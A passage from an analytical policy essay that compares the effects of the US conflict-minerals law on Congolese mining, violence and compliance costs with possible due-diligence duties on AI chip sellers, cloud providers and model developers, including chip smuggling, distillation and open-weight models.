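Much of that increase reflects an improvement that the exposed villages missed. Inside the zone, infant mortality near the mines rose by about 26 per 1,000 compared with villages further away. Outside the zone, where mining continued as world metal prices rose, it fell by about 60 near the mines. The 86 is the difference between these two changes. If the exposed villages would not have benefited as much from the rising prices, the true effect was smaller, although an increase of 26 would still be 43%.

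Several other results support an economic explanation:

- Infant mortality did not rise near gold mines, which largely escaped the boycott because gold is easy to smuggle.
- It did rise near mines where no armed group had been present, as we would expect if buyers left honest suppliers along with the rest.
- Mothers' use of bed nets, which protect against malaria, was 18 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been.
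- Taking account of nearby fighting made almost no difference to the estimate.

But the study has serious weaknesses. Only 23 villages were in the exposed group. To protect people's privacy, the survey had moved each village's coordinates by up to 10 kilometres, so some villages may be in the wrong group. When the researchers allowed for villages in the same territory being affected by the same events, the main estimate was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14), though four of the six versions they ran still were. They also used a single variable for the law, the ban and the companies' refusal, so we can't tell how many deaths to attribute to each. The study is reasonable evidence that a sudden stop in mining killed infants, but the 143% figure is very uncertain.

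### How buyers came back

The collapse was not permanent, and some places avoided it. The UN experts found that production and exports rose in peaceful areas where traders had introduced tagging and due diligence, and fell in the Kivus and Maniema, where they hadn't. Peace may explain part of the difference, but the pattern fits the example of the ten buyers, who could stay once they shared the cost of checking. In an interview with the blog Congo Siasa (2012), the experts called the American law's effect "overall quite positive" and a catalyst for reform.

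By 2016 North Kivu was exporting record amounts of tin and tantalum, according to Callaway, and by the end of 2017 inspection teams had approved 495 Congolese mines as conflict-free. Koch and Kinsbergen (2018), in *Exaggerating unintended effects*, complain that critics of the law, particularly companies that stood to gain from deregulation, kept describing the boycott as if nothing had changed. They also object, in a passage Callaway quotes, that influential studies by Parker and his co-authors used data ending in 2012. This is a good reason not to cite the infant-mortality study as a description of Congo in 2016, but it doesn't weaken the estimate for 2010 to 2012.

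The OECD's standards are meant to prevent this sort of exit. Its guidelines for multinational companies, quoted in OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 25*, advise that staying with a supplier "will often be preferable to disengagement" if there is a realistic prospect of improvement. A company should also consider what harm its departure would do, and IPIS's *Due Diligence and the risk of disengagement* (2023) treats this as part of a responsible exit. A company that dropped a whole region in April 2011 without looking at individual mines did not meet that standard.

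### The dispute over Rwandan coltan

Firms faced the same choice after M23 rebels captured the coltan mines at Rubaya and smugglers took the ore to Rwanda for tagging. According to ITSCI, which runs the main tagging scheme, Global Witness's June 2026 report recommended that buyers leave Rwanda altogether. ITSCI objected that this would punish honest Rwandan miners and contradict the OECD's guidance. Some manufacturers had already stopped buying from anywhere in central Africa.

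ITSCI prefers to remove particular places and companies. It has suspended exporters in Rwanda and stopped work in every area that M23 controls. It has also tried to keep a route open for miners in government-held areas. After M23 took Goma in January 2025, their ore had to take a longer and more expensive route through Maniema. ITSCI has since begun supporting exports from the city of Beni, where the provincial government has moved.

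Both sides can cite the OECD, which prefers that buyers stay with their suppliers, except those linked to rebel groups. The disagreement is mainly about whether buyers can tell Rwandan coltan from coltan mined in Rubaya. If they can, ITSCI's approach is better. If exporters can get false tags as easily as the traders told Global Witness, suspending a few exporters won't make the rest safe, and buyers have a strong case for staying away until someone can check the ore. ITSCI also has an interest in the trade continuing.

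### A dataset that came back

AI has at least one good example of exit followed by repair. LAION-5B was a public list of links to more than 5 billion captioned images on the web, and developers used it to train image generators. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that it included links to 1,008 confirmed images of child abuse. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, took the whole dataset offline.

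LAION then worked with child-protection organisations, which keep lists of known abuse images, and removed 2,236 links. It published the cleaned version in August 2024. Fewer than one in two million links were removed, but developers had no official copy of the rest for eight months. This was still much better than leaving thousands of developers to clean their own copies, which would have been expensive and, for illegal images, legally risky.

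The repair worked because investigators had a list of what to look for. Nobody has such a list for poisoned documents, so the publisher of a poisoned dataset might never be able to show that it had removed them all. LAION also couldn't retrieve old copies or change the models that developers had already trained.

### AI companies that drop whole groups

AI companies have also turned away whole groups of customers. After a TSMC-made chip turned up in a Huawei processor in October 2024, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. TSMC suspended production for Chinese AI chip designers in general, although investigators suspected that one customer had passed the chip to Huawei.

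In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, including China, wherever the companies themselves operate. A Chinese-owned shop in Singapore would lose access even if it only wanted a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries. Anthropic can find out who owns a customer much more easily than what the customer will do. But its stated reasons included national security, so we can't attribute the policy only to the difficulty of checking customers.

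Microsoft took a narrower approach the same month. The Guardian had reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and disabled some storage and AI services for the unit while keeping its other contracts with the Israeli military. A cloud provider can evidently stop one use of its services without dropping the customer, but Microsoft relied on journalists to find that use.

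Developers sometimes leave a market because of its rules. In 2024 Meta denied developers in the European Union access to the versions of its Llama models that can interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation. The licence still let Europeans use products that other companies had built on those models, so the restriction did more to exclude European developers than to protect European users. Other departures have been short. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after the data protection authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data, and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check.

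### When refusal is the aim

A safety rule may be intended to cut off compute to an AI developer that ignores evidence that its models are dangerous, whereas a miner's loss of a buyer is an unintended harm of supply chain rules. The OECD's preference for continuing a business relationship would be a mistake if the cloud provider kept supplying chips through months of discussions while the developer finished training.

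Suspension is a better first step for compute than it was for tin. A provider can stop a training run and let it resume from the last saved copy of the model once the developer has done the missing tests. The developer loses time and perhaps money, but little of its work. A long suspension could still bankrupt a start-up, so the provider should have to say what evidence would end the suspension.

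Providers may refuse customers merely because they are expensive to check. Suppose a law made cloud providers liable for renting large clusters to unsafe developers. A provider could accept Google's or OpenAI's published safety reports and turn away every university and new company, whether or not their work was risky. Lawmakers could make this less likely by letting developers use one independent evaluation with every provider, so that a small developer pays for it only once. They could also require providers to justify any refusal by the developer's own conduct rather than its size or nationality.

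Buyers of data and base models have less reason to worry about the harm of leaving a supplier, since a bookkeeping company that switches to another model rarely ruins anybody. But if customers leave every developer that admits to a flaw, developers will learn not to disclose flaws. If a buyer instead switches off the risky feature and stays for a few weeks while the developer fixes the disclosed problem, other developers have a reason to report theirs.

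## Whether the harm shrinks or moves elsewhere

When foreign buyers abandoned the tin and tantalum mines of eastern Congo in 2011, the armed groups that had lived off those mines lost income but kept their weapons. Congress hoped that cutting their income would reduce the fighting. But the groups could also look for money elsewhere, and then the American law would move the violence without reducing it.

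Researchers have studied this question repeatedly, mostly with the same two sources. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) records the date, place and type of violent events, using news reports and local organisations, and IPIS maps the mines. Researchers still disagree about what happened, partly because they ask slightly different questions.

### Why a militia might give up a tin mine

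Parker and Vadheim compare the armed groups to a mafia. At one mine surveyed before the law, 12 soldiers charged everyone 500 to 1,000 Congolese francs to enter. A group that collects this kind of tax has a reason to keep other gunmen away, because miners who have just been robbed can't pay. Economists call such a group a "stationary bandit". Its rule may be brutal, but there is usually less violence than when several groups compete.

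The boycott reduced what an armed group could earn by taxing tin, tantalum or tungsten (the 3T minerals). The group could accept a lower income, start robbing civilians, or attack a rival that controlled something more valuable. Parker and Vadheim expected more looting around 3T mines, followed by battles over gold, which still had buyers.

The American law also covered gold but had much less effect on it. Gold is easier to smuggle because a valuable amount fits in a pocket, while 3T ore is bulky and contains waste rock. The GAO adds that most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the American rule doesn't reach. It also notes that gold is easy to melt and separate from the surrounding rock, which might otherwise help to identify the mine. Stoop and colleagues cite satellite images in which deforestation slowed around 3T mines after the law but not around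 gold mines, which is consistent with this account.

### What the studies of violence found

Parker and Vadheim (2017) used the locations of 659 mines and records of violence from 2004 to 2012 to compare the territories (roughly, counties) most exposed to the law with others in eastern Congo, before and after July 2010. As in the study of infant deaths, they defined exposure by the ban and the map of conflict mines. They estimated that the law made looting at least 143% more likely. Battles also shifted towards gold territories.

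Their list of mines came from early surveys, which may have over-represented places that were easy to reach. Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines and three more years of data, and counted 27 of 70 territories as exposed. The table shows their estimates for an exposed territory with the average number of gold mines, about 47. The final column is the average before the law plus their estimated increase.

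| Event | Chance in any month before the law | Estimated increase | Chance after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 12.7% | 44% | About 18% |
| Looting | 3.7% | 51% | About 6% |
| Violence against civilians | 11.9% | 28% | About 15% |

In the quarter of territories with the most gold mines, the chance of a battle more than doubled. In exposed territories without gold mines, none of these three kinds of violence rose significantly. Weak evidence also suggests that looting fell where 3T mines were most common.

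If fighters move from an exposed territory into a neighbouring one, violence rises in both, and comparing the two understates the damage. Bloem (2023), in *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, therefore compared the whole of the DRC with African countries the law did not cover. An earlier summary of this work, *The Unintended Consequences of Regulating 'Conflict Minerals' in Africa's Great Lakes Region*, reports that an average Congolese district had a violent event in one month out of seven before the law, and that the rate then roughly doubled. When Bloem tested other countries as if the law had applied to them instead, few showed such a large change.

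Bloem also found that the number of workers at the targeted mines fell by about half, which may have made it easier for armed groups to recruit. But a comparison between countries can't separate the law's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in the DRC after 2010, including M23's first rebellion in 2012. Bloem found no effect when combining all the countries covered by the law.

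Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across at the equator. Using data from 2010 to 2019, they compared squares with and without large industrial mines, in countries covered by the law and in countries outside it, before and after the end of 2014, the first year companies reported. Conflicts in the covered countries' mining regions fell by about 35% relative to other regions.

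Most of the mines that armed groups prey on are small, so Baik and colleagues also looked at hand-dug mines in eastern Congo. They found that conflict fell significantly after 2014 in territories where 3T mining was common. They also found weak evidence that conflict rose where gold mining was common.

The GAO found no fall in violence when it extended the comparison between Congolese territories to 2022. In exposed territories with an average number of gold mines, a violent event became 43% to 95% more likely in any given month, depending on the version of the analysis. For each neighbouring country, the GAO built an artificial comparison from data on other countries and found no likely effect.

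The SEC objected that the GAO used flawed methods, inferred cause and effect without good grounds, and blamed the SEC's rule for changes that began with the law two years earlier. The GAO revised its model and added tests, but its main findings stayed the same.

Rockmore and colleagues published similar results in April 2026. In exposed territories with an average number of gold mines, violent events became 69% more likely and battles 102% more likely. They found no overall fall in violence. Their data, period and method are almost identical to the GAO's, and they thank several GAO staff members, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

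### Why the researchers disagree

The most important difference is the date they treat as the start of the law. Baik and colleagues use 2015, while the others use July 2010. Suppose a mining district had 10 violent events a year before the law, 20 a year from July 2010 through 2014, and 13 a year after that. A researcher who starts in 2015 would find a 35% fall. One who starts in 2010 would point out that violence was still 30% higher than before the law.

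Baik and colleagues argue that the rule's effects could appear only after 2014, because most companies couldn't tell that year whether their products contained conflict minerals, and the US government did not provide a list of the world's smelters until late in the year. Looking for effects after 2014 is a reasonable way to study what reporting added. But their data begin in 2010, so they have almost nothing from before the boycott. Rockmore and colleagues are right that this makes the study a poor test of whether the law as a whole helped the Congolese.

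Comparing mining districts with other districts can also exaggerate the benefit if violence moves from one to the other. Suppose a militia moves ten attacks from a mining district to a farming district. The total hasn't changed, but the mining district has ten fewer attacks and the farming district has ten more, so a comparison of the two would show an improvement of 20. Baik and colleagues' main estimate could exaggerate the benefit in this way, although we don't know by how much. It also relies on industrial mines, which often have strong security. An expert told the GAO that armed groups left some areas when companies industrialised the mines there.

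The Kivu Security Tracker began work in eastern Congo in 2017, and events that only the tracker had reported rose from 6% of ACLED's events there that year to 38% in 2018. Part of any apparent rise in violence in the later years could therefore come from better recording. Rockmore and colleagues removed those events and still found a similar increase around gold mines. Better recording is also unlikely to explain the 35% fall that Baik and colleagues found, because it would usually make a fall harder to see.

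The two sides may disagree less about 3T mines than they seem to. When Rockmore and colleagues grouped territories by number of 3T mines, the groups with the fewest and the most mines had less violence after the law. They describe this as an increase in their text, but the figures in their table are negative, and the GAO reports a reduction in the same groups.

The rise in violence around gold is less certain than the agreement between several studies suggests. Chang and Christensen looked at whether individual towns and villages, rather than whole territories, had gold-bearing rock within 10 kilometres, and found no significant change in conflict when the law passed. On balance, the law probably did not reduce total violence. Reporting may have helped around 3T mines after 2014, and violence may well have grown around gold, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

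### What happened around certified gold mines

Chang and Christensen's main study follows violence from place to place after officials selected a mine for conflict-free certification. They compared selected gold mines with other gold mines in the same territory, using first inspections between 2011 and 2019. Over the three years after the first inspection, the chance of a conflict in a given year changed as follows:

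| Distance from the mine | Change in the chance of conflict |
|---|---|
| Within 10 km | Down 8.4 percentage points |
| 25–50 km | Up 1.9 points |
| 50–75 km | Up 5.1 points |

Conflict near the mine fell by about 31% of the average level, but the whole 75-kilometre circle saw little net change. Territories with more certified mines were not more peaceful either. The changes were in battles, looting and other violence by armed groups, with little effect on riots and protests.

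The likely explanation is that certification gives militias a reason to hide. Inspectors make first visits to only about 2% of known mines each year, but they return at least annually to any mine they have selected. A mine that fails inspection must sell to smugglers at a lower price, so the militia that taxes it also loses money. Inspectors notice looting more easily than quiet taxation.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the return visits matter. A mine sells $100,000 of gold a year and a militia takes 10%. Smugglers pay 20% less than legal buyers, so a failed inspection would reduce the militia's income from $10,000 to $8,000. By spending $500 on keeping order at the mine, the militia can lower its chance of being caught from 90% to 20%. If an inspection is certain, this saves it an average of $1,400 (70% of $2,000). If the chance of an inspection is only 2%, it saves an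 average of $28, which is too little to justify spending the $500.

A militia with few fighters may then move them from uncertified mines to keep the certified one calm. This makes the uncertified mines more dangerous, and the certified mine may go on financing the militia. Officials could have produced a similar pattern by choosing mines that were about to become safer, but Chang and Christensen found no sign that they chose individual mines based on recent trends in violence. Officials also probably could not have predicted the rise 50 kilometres away.

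### When a harm is likely to move

The pattern suggests that a harm is likely to move when the people causing it have a close substitute that is harder to trace. A militia can buy rifles with money from gold as easily as with money from tantalum, even though gold cannot replace tantalum in a capacitor. A regulator who looked only at what manufacturers could use instead would have missed that the militia could switch to gold.

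The law has to cover the substitute, and regulators have to be able to trace it. Coverage alone wasn't enough in the American case, where the law included gold from the start.

Much less of the activity moves when the substitute is poor. Moreau-Kastler (2026), in *No Blood in my Mobile*, compared the 3T trade with trade in other minerals and from other countries, and estimated that 3T exports from the DRC and its neighbours were 76.5% lower than they would otherwise have been. About 18% of that drop came from traders sending minerals through "legal havens", countries whose laws make it easy to conceal who is buying and selling. Those countries then exported more to places where American companies' metal suppliers were based.

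Avoiding the law was therefore possible but unattractive for most of the trade. Local 3T prices fell by about 16%, and the havens kept part of the profit. This doesn't show that armed groups became poorer overall, because Moreau-Kastler measured 3T trade, not the groups' income from gold, robbery or roadblocks.

A developer who can't buy advanced chips could obtain smuggled ones, rent chips abroad, use Chinese-made chips, train on the outputs of another company's model or adapt an open-weight model. Most of the evidence comes from American controls on China, so it shows how companies get round restrictions on compute. It does not show that those companies build AI less carefully than others.

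Moving a dangerous model's training to another country may protect nobody, because the model can still be used against people anywhere. In the minerals trade, by contrast, a battle that moves 50 kilometres spares the people near the original mine.

### Chips sold through front companies

The clearest recent example involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The following account comes from a Financial Times investigation summarised in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean news article:

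1. The US government restricted exports to Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, in March 2023. It did not restrict Inspur's American affiliate Aivres, which could go on buying NVIDIA chips.
2. NVIDIA asked large buyers for at least three years of company records and evidence that most of their owners and managers were not Chinese nationals.
3. Megaspeed grew out of the overseas business of a Chinese games company. Companies in China could obtain chips through foreign businesses like this without appearing as the buyers.
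4. In the year from December 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate imported products with a declared value of $4.6 billion from Aivres. People familiar with the trade said that many of the chips went on to China, where they sold for several times the normal price.

The document checks focused on the buyer's identity, much as an auditor at a smelter checks the paperwork for a sack of ore. Inspecting the chips revealed more. In late 2024, US officials found advanced chips still in their boxes at Megaspeed's Malaysian site and took this as a sign that someone might be planning to send them to China.

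In a joint statement, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say their investigation began in 2024. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month that American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed. The case then became a criminal investigation. Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported no charges against Megaspeed or NVIDIA as of 11 November 2026.

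This is probably not an isolated problem. The joint statement mentions 17 people charged in six other investigations, over chips worth billions of dollars. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports that universities under US restrictions also obtained chips. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States that bought advanced chips and then leased or sold some of them to companies in Southeast Asia. A seller that checked only whether its customer was American would have missed these leases and sales.

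Investigators may be getting better at detecting where chips end up. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of NVIDIA's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. If the method is reliable, investigators can sometimes tell from a finished model what hardware its developer used, whereas no test of a finished capacitor can identify the mine its minerals came from. But they still could not tell from the model whether someone had smuggled the chips into China or rented them in Malaysia.

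### Renting abroad and building at home

Before the November 2026 rule on remote access, Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad legally. That summer, for example, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had gained access to advanced NVIDIA chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping these arrangements by August.

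For a model-safety regulator, a rented chip is much easier to deal with than a smuggled one, because the data centre can identify the user and cut off access. If a licence requirement drives a developer to smuggled chips instead, the regulator loses both advantages. The closest parallel with gold is that closing the visible route makes the hidden one more attractive.

Smuggling has limits, though. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity in one place, and a smuggler can't easily get repairs from the manufacturer. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. NVIDIA said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched. Even if the report was accurate, thousands of chips are far fewer than the 100,000 in xAI's original Colossus system.

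Chinese-made chips don't pass through American sellers, so American suppliers can't withhold them. This limits due diligence much as hard-to-trace chips would, though Chinese-made chips are not especially hard to trace. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang has warned that export controls encourage Chinese companies to develop these alternatives. NVIDIA would benefit from looser controls, but the argument is plausible. China Money Network reports that Beijing may be hesitant to buy even the NVIDIA chips that Washington now allows, because China's own industry is improving.

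The substitute is still limited. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA, and its best chips use energy less efficiently. If both sites ran at full capacity, a training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take the Huawei site about 14 months. The estimate compares two sites, not the total compute of two countries, so a Chinese developer might do better by combining several sites.

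### Copying what another model has learned

A developer can save compute through distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training its own model on the answers. The developer still needs chips, but it can benefit from the much larger amount of compute that another company has already used.

The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

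People disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls leave Chinese developers a very effective way to catch up, but neither side has published evidence separating the effect of distillation from that of better engineering or more compute.

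Distillation is hard to trace because each question can look like an ordinary customer's request. A company distilling a model can spread its requests over many accounts or buy access through an intermediary. The stronger model's developer is best placed to notice, because it can look for accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions. A duty to vet customers would therefore need to cover developers that sell access to models as well as companies that sell chips.

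Open-weight models are even harder to control, because there may be no seller. If a cloud provider won't let a group train a large model, the group can download one and adapt it with much less compute. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack could use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is still good at hacking, without getting a large cluster from a chipmaker or cloud provider.

Supplier duties could still affect which open-weight models exist, because someone has to train each one first, but they can do very little once a model is published. A compute duty that applied only to companies selling access to their models would make this problem worse by encouraging developers to publish their models instead.

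### Does a slower or dearer route buy enough time?

Defenders of controls can reply that controls can help even when developers can find substitutes. Smuggled chips cost more, Chinese ones are less efficient, and a developer that distils a model must wait until someone else has built it. If controls delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a year, other people have an extra year to prepare.

How long this delays a developer depends on how quickly AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year on average. If the cost of an ability falls that fast, a developer that pays three times the normal price is only about five months behind. The table compares this with a much slower decline.

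| Developer's disadvantage | Delay if costs fall 13-fold a year | Delay if costs fall 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 3 times as much for compute | 5 months | 12 months |
| Has one-fourteenth as much compute | 12 months | 29 months |

These figures are only illustrative, since training costs may not fall as fast as the running costs Epoch AI measured. The calculation also assumes the two developers have the same budget and differ in nothing else. The delay could be shorter if a developer uses distillation or an open-weight model, and longer if skilled engineers are scarce.

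The delay would also recur with each new ability, as long as the disadvantage lasted. Five months is enough time to warn software companies about a new kind of attack and fix some of the weaknesses it exploits, but it may not be enough to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations. The case for delay is therefore much stronger when a government has a plan for using the time.

Averages can also hide which developers take the slower route of buying smuggled chips. Suppose ten developers want large clusters, and two of them intend to skip safety tests. A due diligence duty leads the other eight to accept supervision, but those two buy smuggled chips. The regulator now supervises 80% of the developers but has only delayed the two that pose the danger. The minerals studies raise the same concern, because it was easier to measure how much trade left the Congo than how much violence remained.

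Even so, the two careless developers would probably have fewer chips than they wanted and might have to train smaller models. Controls are most useful against projects that need a great deal of compute in one place, so they might work well against a reckless company at the frontier. They are least useful against projects that can start from somebody else's model, and might have almost no effect on a small group adapting an open-weight model.

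A legal, supervised way to buy chips could keep some developers from operating in secret. Kenyon cites approvals for nearly 900,000 advanced NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Developers who can get enough chips legally have less reason to pay smugglers, and officials can attach conditions to the sales. But the more chips officials approve, the less the controls delay developers. For a model-safety duty, this tradeoff would make sense only if the conditions included testing the models, because knowing where a developer is does little to make its next model safer.

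## What compliance costs and who pays

When the SEC adopted the US conflict minerals rule in August 2012, it forecast that compliance would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at first and, as the GAO records, $207 million to $609 million a year after that. Opponents of supply chain duties have quoted the first figure ever since. That figure was several times too high, but small companies and African miners still paid a lot for their size. Small AI developers could also face high costs for their size.

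### How the forecasts compare with the outcome

Several groups sent forecasts of compliance costs to the SEC before it finished the rule. The highest came from the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a lobbying group. *A Critical Analysis of the SEC and NAM Economic Impact Models* (Bayer, 2011) presented Tulane University's forecast, which the office of a senator who supported the law had requested. Claigan, an environmental consultancy, thought both forecasts were far too high, according to the text of the rule on GovInfo.

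In June 2014, Tulane surveyed the roughly 1,300 companies that had just filed reports, and 112 answered. Scaling up their answers gave a total compliance cost of $709.7 million, or an average of $545,962 per company, according to a summary on JD Supra.

| Estimate | First-year cost | Does it include suppliers' costs? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC's proposed rule, 2010 | $71.2 million | No |
| Claigan, 2011 | $388 million | No |
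| SEC's final rule, 2012 | $3–4 billion | Yes |
| Tulane's forecast, 2011 | $7.93 billion | Yes |
| NAM, 2011 | $9–16 billion | Partly |
| Tulane's survey, 2014 | $710 million | No |

*Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High*, a post on the law blog The Race to the Bottom, concludes that the SEC "came quite close" in estimating the cost. But it compares the outcome with the $71.2 million estimate in the proposed rule. That estimate was a tenth of what the survey found, and the SEC had already replaced it.

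Accounts also differ on which year the survey covers. Posner (2015) assigns the $709.7 million to the second year of filings, which covered 2014. That can't be right, because a metals-industry note, MSCI's *SEC's Conflict Minerals Rule Cost $709.7 Million* (2014), published the same total in October 2014, months before those filings were due. The first reports, covering calendar year 2013, were due on 31 May 2014 (SEC, 2012), and Tulane's survey followed that deadline. The figure therefore covers the first reports and includes the cost of setting up new systems.

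### Why the first year cost less

Much of the gap between Tulane's two figures arises because its forecast included suppliers' costs, while its survey covered only the companies that file reports. The forecast was $5.1 billion for suppliers and $2.8 billion for the filing companies.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the number of companies. Tulane and NAM both used the SEC's estimate that the rule would cover 5,994 companies, but only about 1,300 filed. SEC staff had reached that estimate by counting companies in industries likely to use the minerals.

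| Cost per filing company | Tulane's forecast | Tulane's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time and outside advisers | $4,300 | $439,000 |
| Computer systems | $427,600 | $106,400 |
| Audits | $34,500 | $500 |
| Total | $466,500 | $546,000 |

Each company spent more than Tulane had forecast. They spent most of the money on people rather than on the expensive software Tulane had expected them to buy.

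Several things kept the work from costing more. Companies could send suppliers a questionnaire written by an industry group, then compare the smelters named in the replies with the group's public list of audited ones. Schwartz and Nelson report in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule* that most companies did little else. Few needed an audit, and a company that couldn't trace its minerals could say so and stop. According to Posner, about 90% of the companies that filed a full report in the second year couldn't determine whether their products were conflict free.

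That description is hard to reconcile with an average of $546,000. The 112 companies that answered may have had unusually large programmes, and companies have a reason to exaggerate what a regulation costs them. iPoint-systems, which sells reporting software, surveyed its users, and 74% of respondents put their initial costs below $35,000. The two surveys could both be right if a few very large companies spent millions. Schwartz and Nelson think Tulane's total is probably closer to the truth than the SEC's but warn against relying on it. The first year probably cost the filing companies hundreds of millions of dollars, but more precise figures don't deserve much trust.

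### How the SEC reached $3–4 billion

The SEC did not build its own model. According to Schwartz and Nelson, it took the models from Tulane and NAM, changed a few numbers in each, and used the two results as the ends of its range. They identify three main kinds of error:

- **Costs the rule did not impose.** NAM had included $1.39 billion for audits of small suppliers, which the rule doesn't require. The SEC relabelled this as suppliers' "due diligence" and kept it, so it made up a third of the higher estimate. It also left in the full cost of company audits, although its final rule let most companies skip them for at least two years.
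- **Weak data.** Tulane relied heavily on an electronics-industry survey that had 60 responses from 3,839 companies. Only seven gave a figure for computer systems, and their answers ranged from $12,500 to $750,000.
- **Arbitrary changes.** The SEC needed the number of suppliers that handle conflict minerals. It used 278,000, which was NAM's count of all small and medium-sized American manufacturers. NAM itself thought the rule would affect only a fifth of them.

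The SEC put no dollar value on the benefits of its conflict minerals rule. Schwartz and Nelson doubt it could have, since it would have had to price the prevention of a rape in Congo and predict how many rapes the rule would prevent. A regulator weighing an AI safety duty would have similar trouble pricing a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. It could at least count the covered companies more carefully than the SEC did.

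### What small companies paid

Companies with less than $100 million in revenue spent $190,330 on average, about a third as much as larger ones. GreenSoft's *U.S. Conflict Minerals Law Cost Issuers Over 700 Million to Comply*, a software vendor's blog post, puts this spending at 0.007% of revenue for small companies and 0.00125% for large ones.

These percentages can't be right. For a company with revenue of $100 million or less, $190,330 is at least 0.19% of revenue, and it would be 0.007% only if revenue were about $2.7 billion. Somebody probably added a percent sign to a decimal fraction. If so, the figure for small companies would be 0.7%, which fits an average revenue of about $27 million, and the figure for large companies would be 0.125%. Small companies would then have paid over five times as much relative to their revenue.

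We would expect smaller companies to spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance, because much of the work is the same for everyone. Claigan assumed that a company with ten times the revenue would spend only 2.5 times as much. Under its first estimate, a company with $1 billion in revenue would pay $315,000, or 0.03% of revenue, while one with $100 million would pay $126,000, or 0.13%.

### Costs passed back to the mines

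Tulane's survey also left out the people at the start of the supply chain. In a 2021 paper for the OECD, *Costs and Value of Due Diligence in Mineral Supply Chains*, Gillard and Abelson report that ITSCI, the tagging scheme for central African ore, gets 97% of its funding from miners, traders and exporters. Companies further down the chain that pay for its information contribute less than 1%.

Studies in Rwanda put the total cost of due diligence at 2–4% of the value of exported minerals, while ITSCI puts it at about 2.2%. Even the lower figure is roughly three times the share of revenue that small American companies probably paid. ITSCI raises most of the money through a levy, which it usually collects from international traders. Anecdotal evidence suggests that exporters pass the cost back to their own suppliers. The levy depends on the weight and type of ore but doesn't follow world prices.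 For example, a levy of $250 a tonne would take 2.5% of the value of ore worth $10,000 a tonne, and 5% if the price halved.

Société Minière de Bisunzu, Congo's biggest coltan miner at the time, gave notice that it was leaving ITSCI because it could no longer pay "higher and higher costs". Engineering News' *Congolese mining company leaves ITSCI certification scheme over cost* reports that many other companies had complained but stayed because they feared they couldn't sell untagged ore. The head of Rwanda's mining association put the cost at $130 to $180 a tonne, though Gillard and Abelson note that this may include government fees.

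Many miners told the OECD that tagged ore doesn't sell for more, and that the only benefit they see in tagging is being able to sell at all. They might accept the cost if tagging raised the price. One study found higher prices at Congolese mines that had passed an inspection, but that may be because those mines were closer to trading centres.

In AI, who pays would depend on bargaining power. NVIDIA and the big cloud providers could probably pass the cost of customer checks on to start-ups through higher prices. A small data vendor selling to Google would be more like the Congolese miner and might have to absorb the cost of documenting its data.

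### Why one shared audit is cheaper

The minerals industry saves a lot of money by auditing each smelter once for everyone. Gillard and Abelson put the average cost of a smelter audit at roughly $6,000 to $7,000, about a tenth of the $60,000 that one tin-industry body had forecast to the SEC.

Suppose 100 manufacturers all use metal from the same 50 smelters, and an audit costs $6,500.

| Arrangement | Audits | Total cost | Cost per manufacturer |
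|---|---|---|---|
| Each manufacturer audits every smelter | 5,000 | $32.5 million | $325,000 |
| They share one audit of each smelter | 50 | $325,000 | $3,250 |

The smelters also answer the same questions once instead of 100 times, although all 100 manufacturers then depend on the same auditor.

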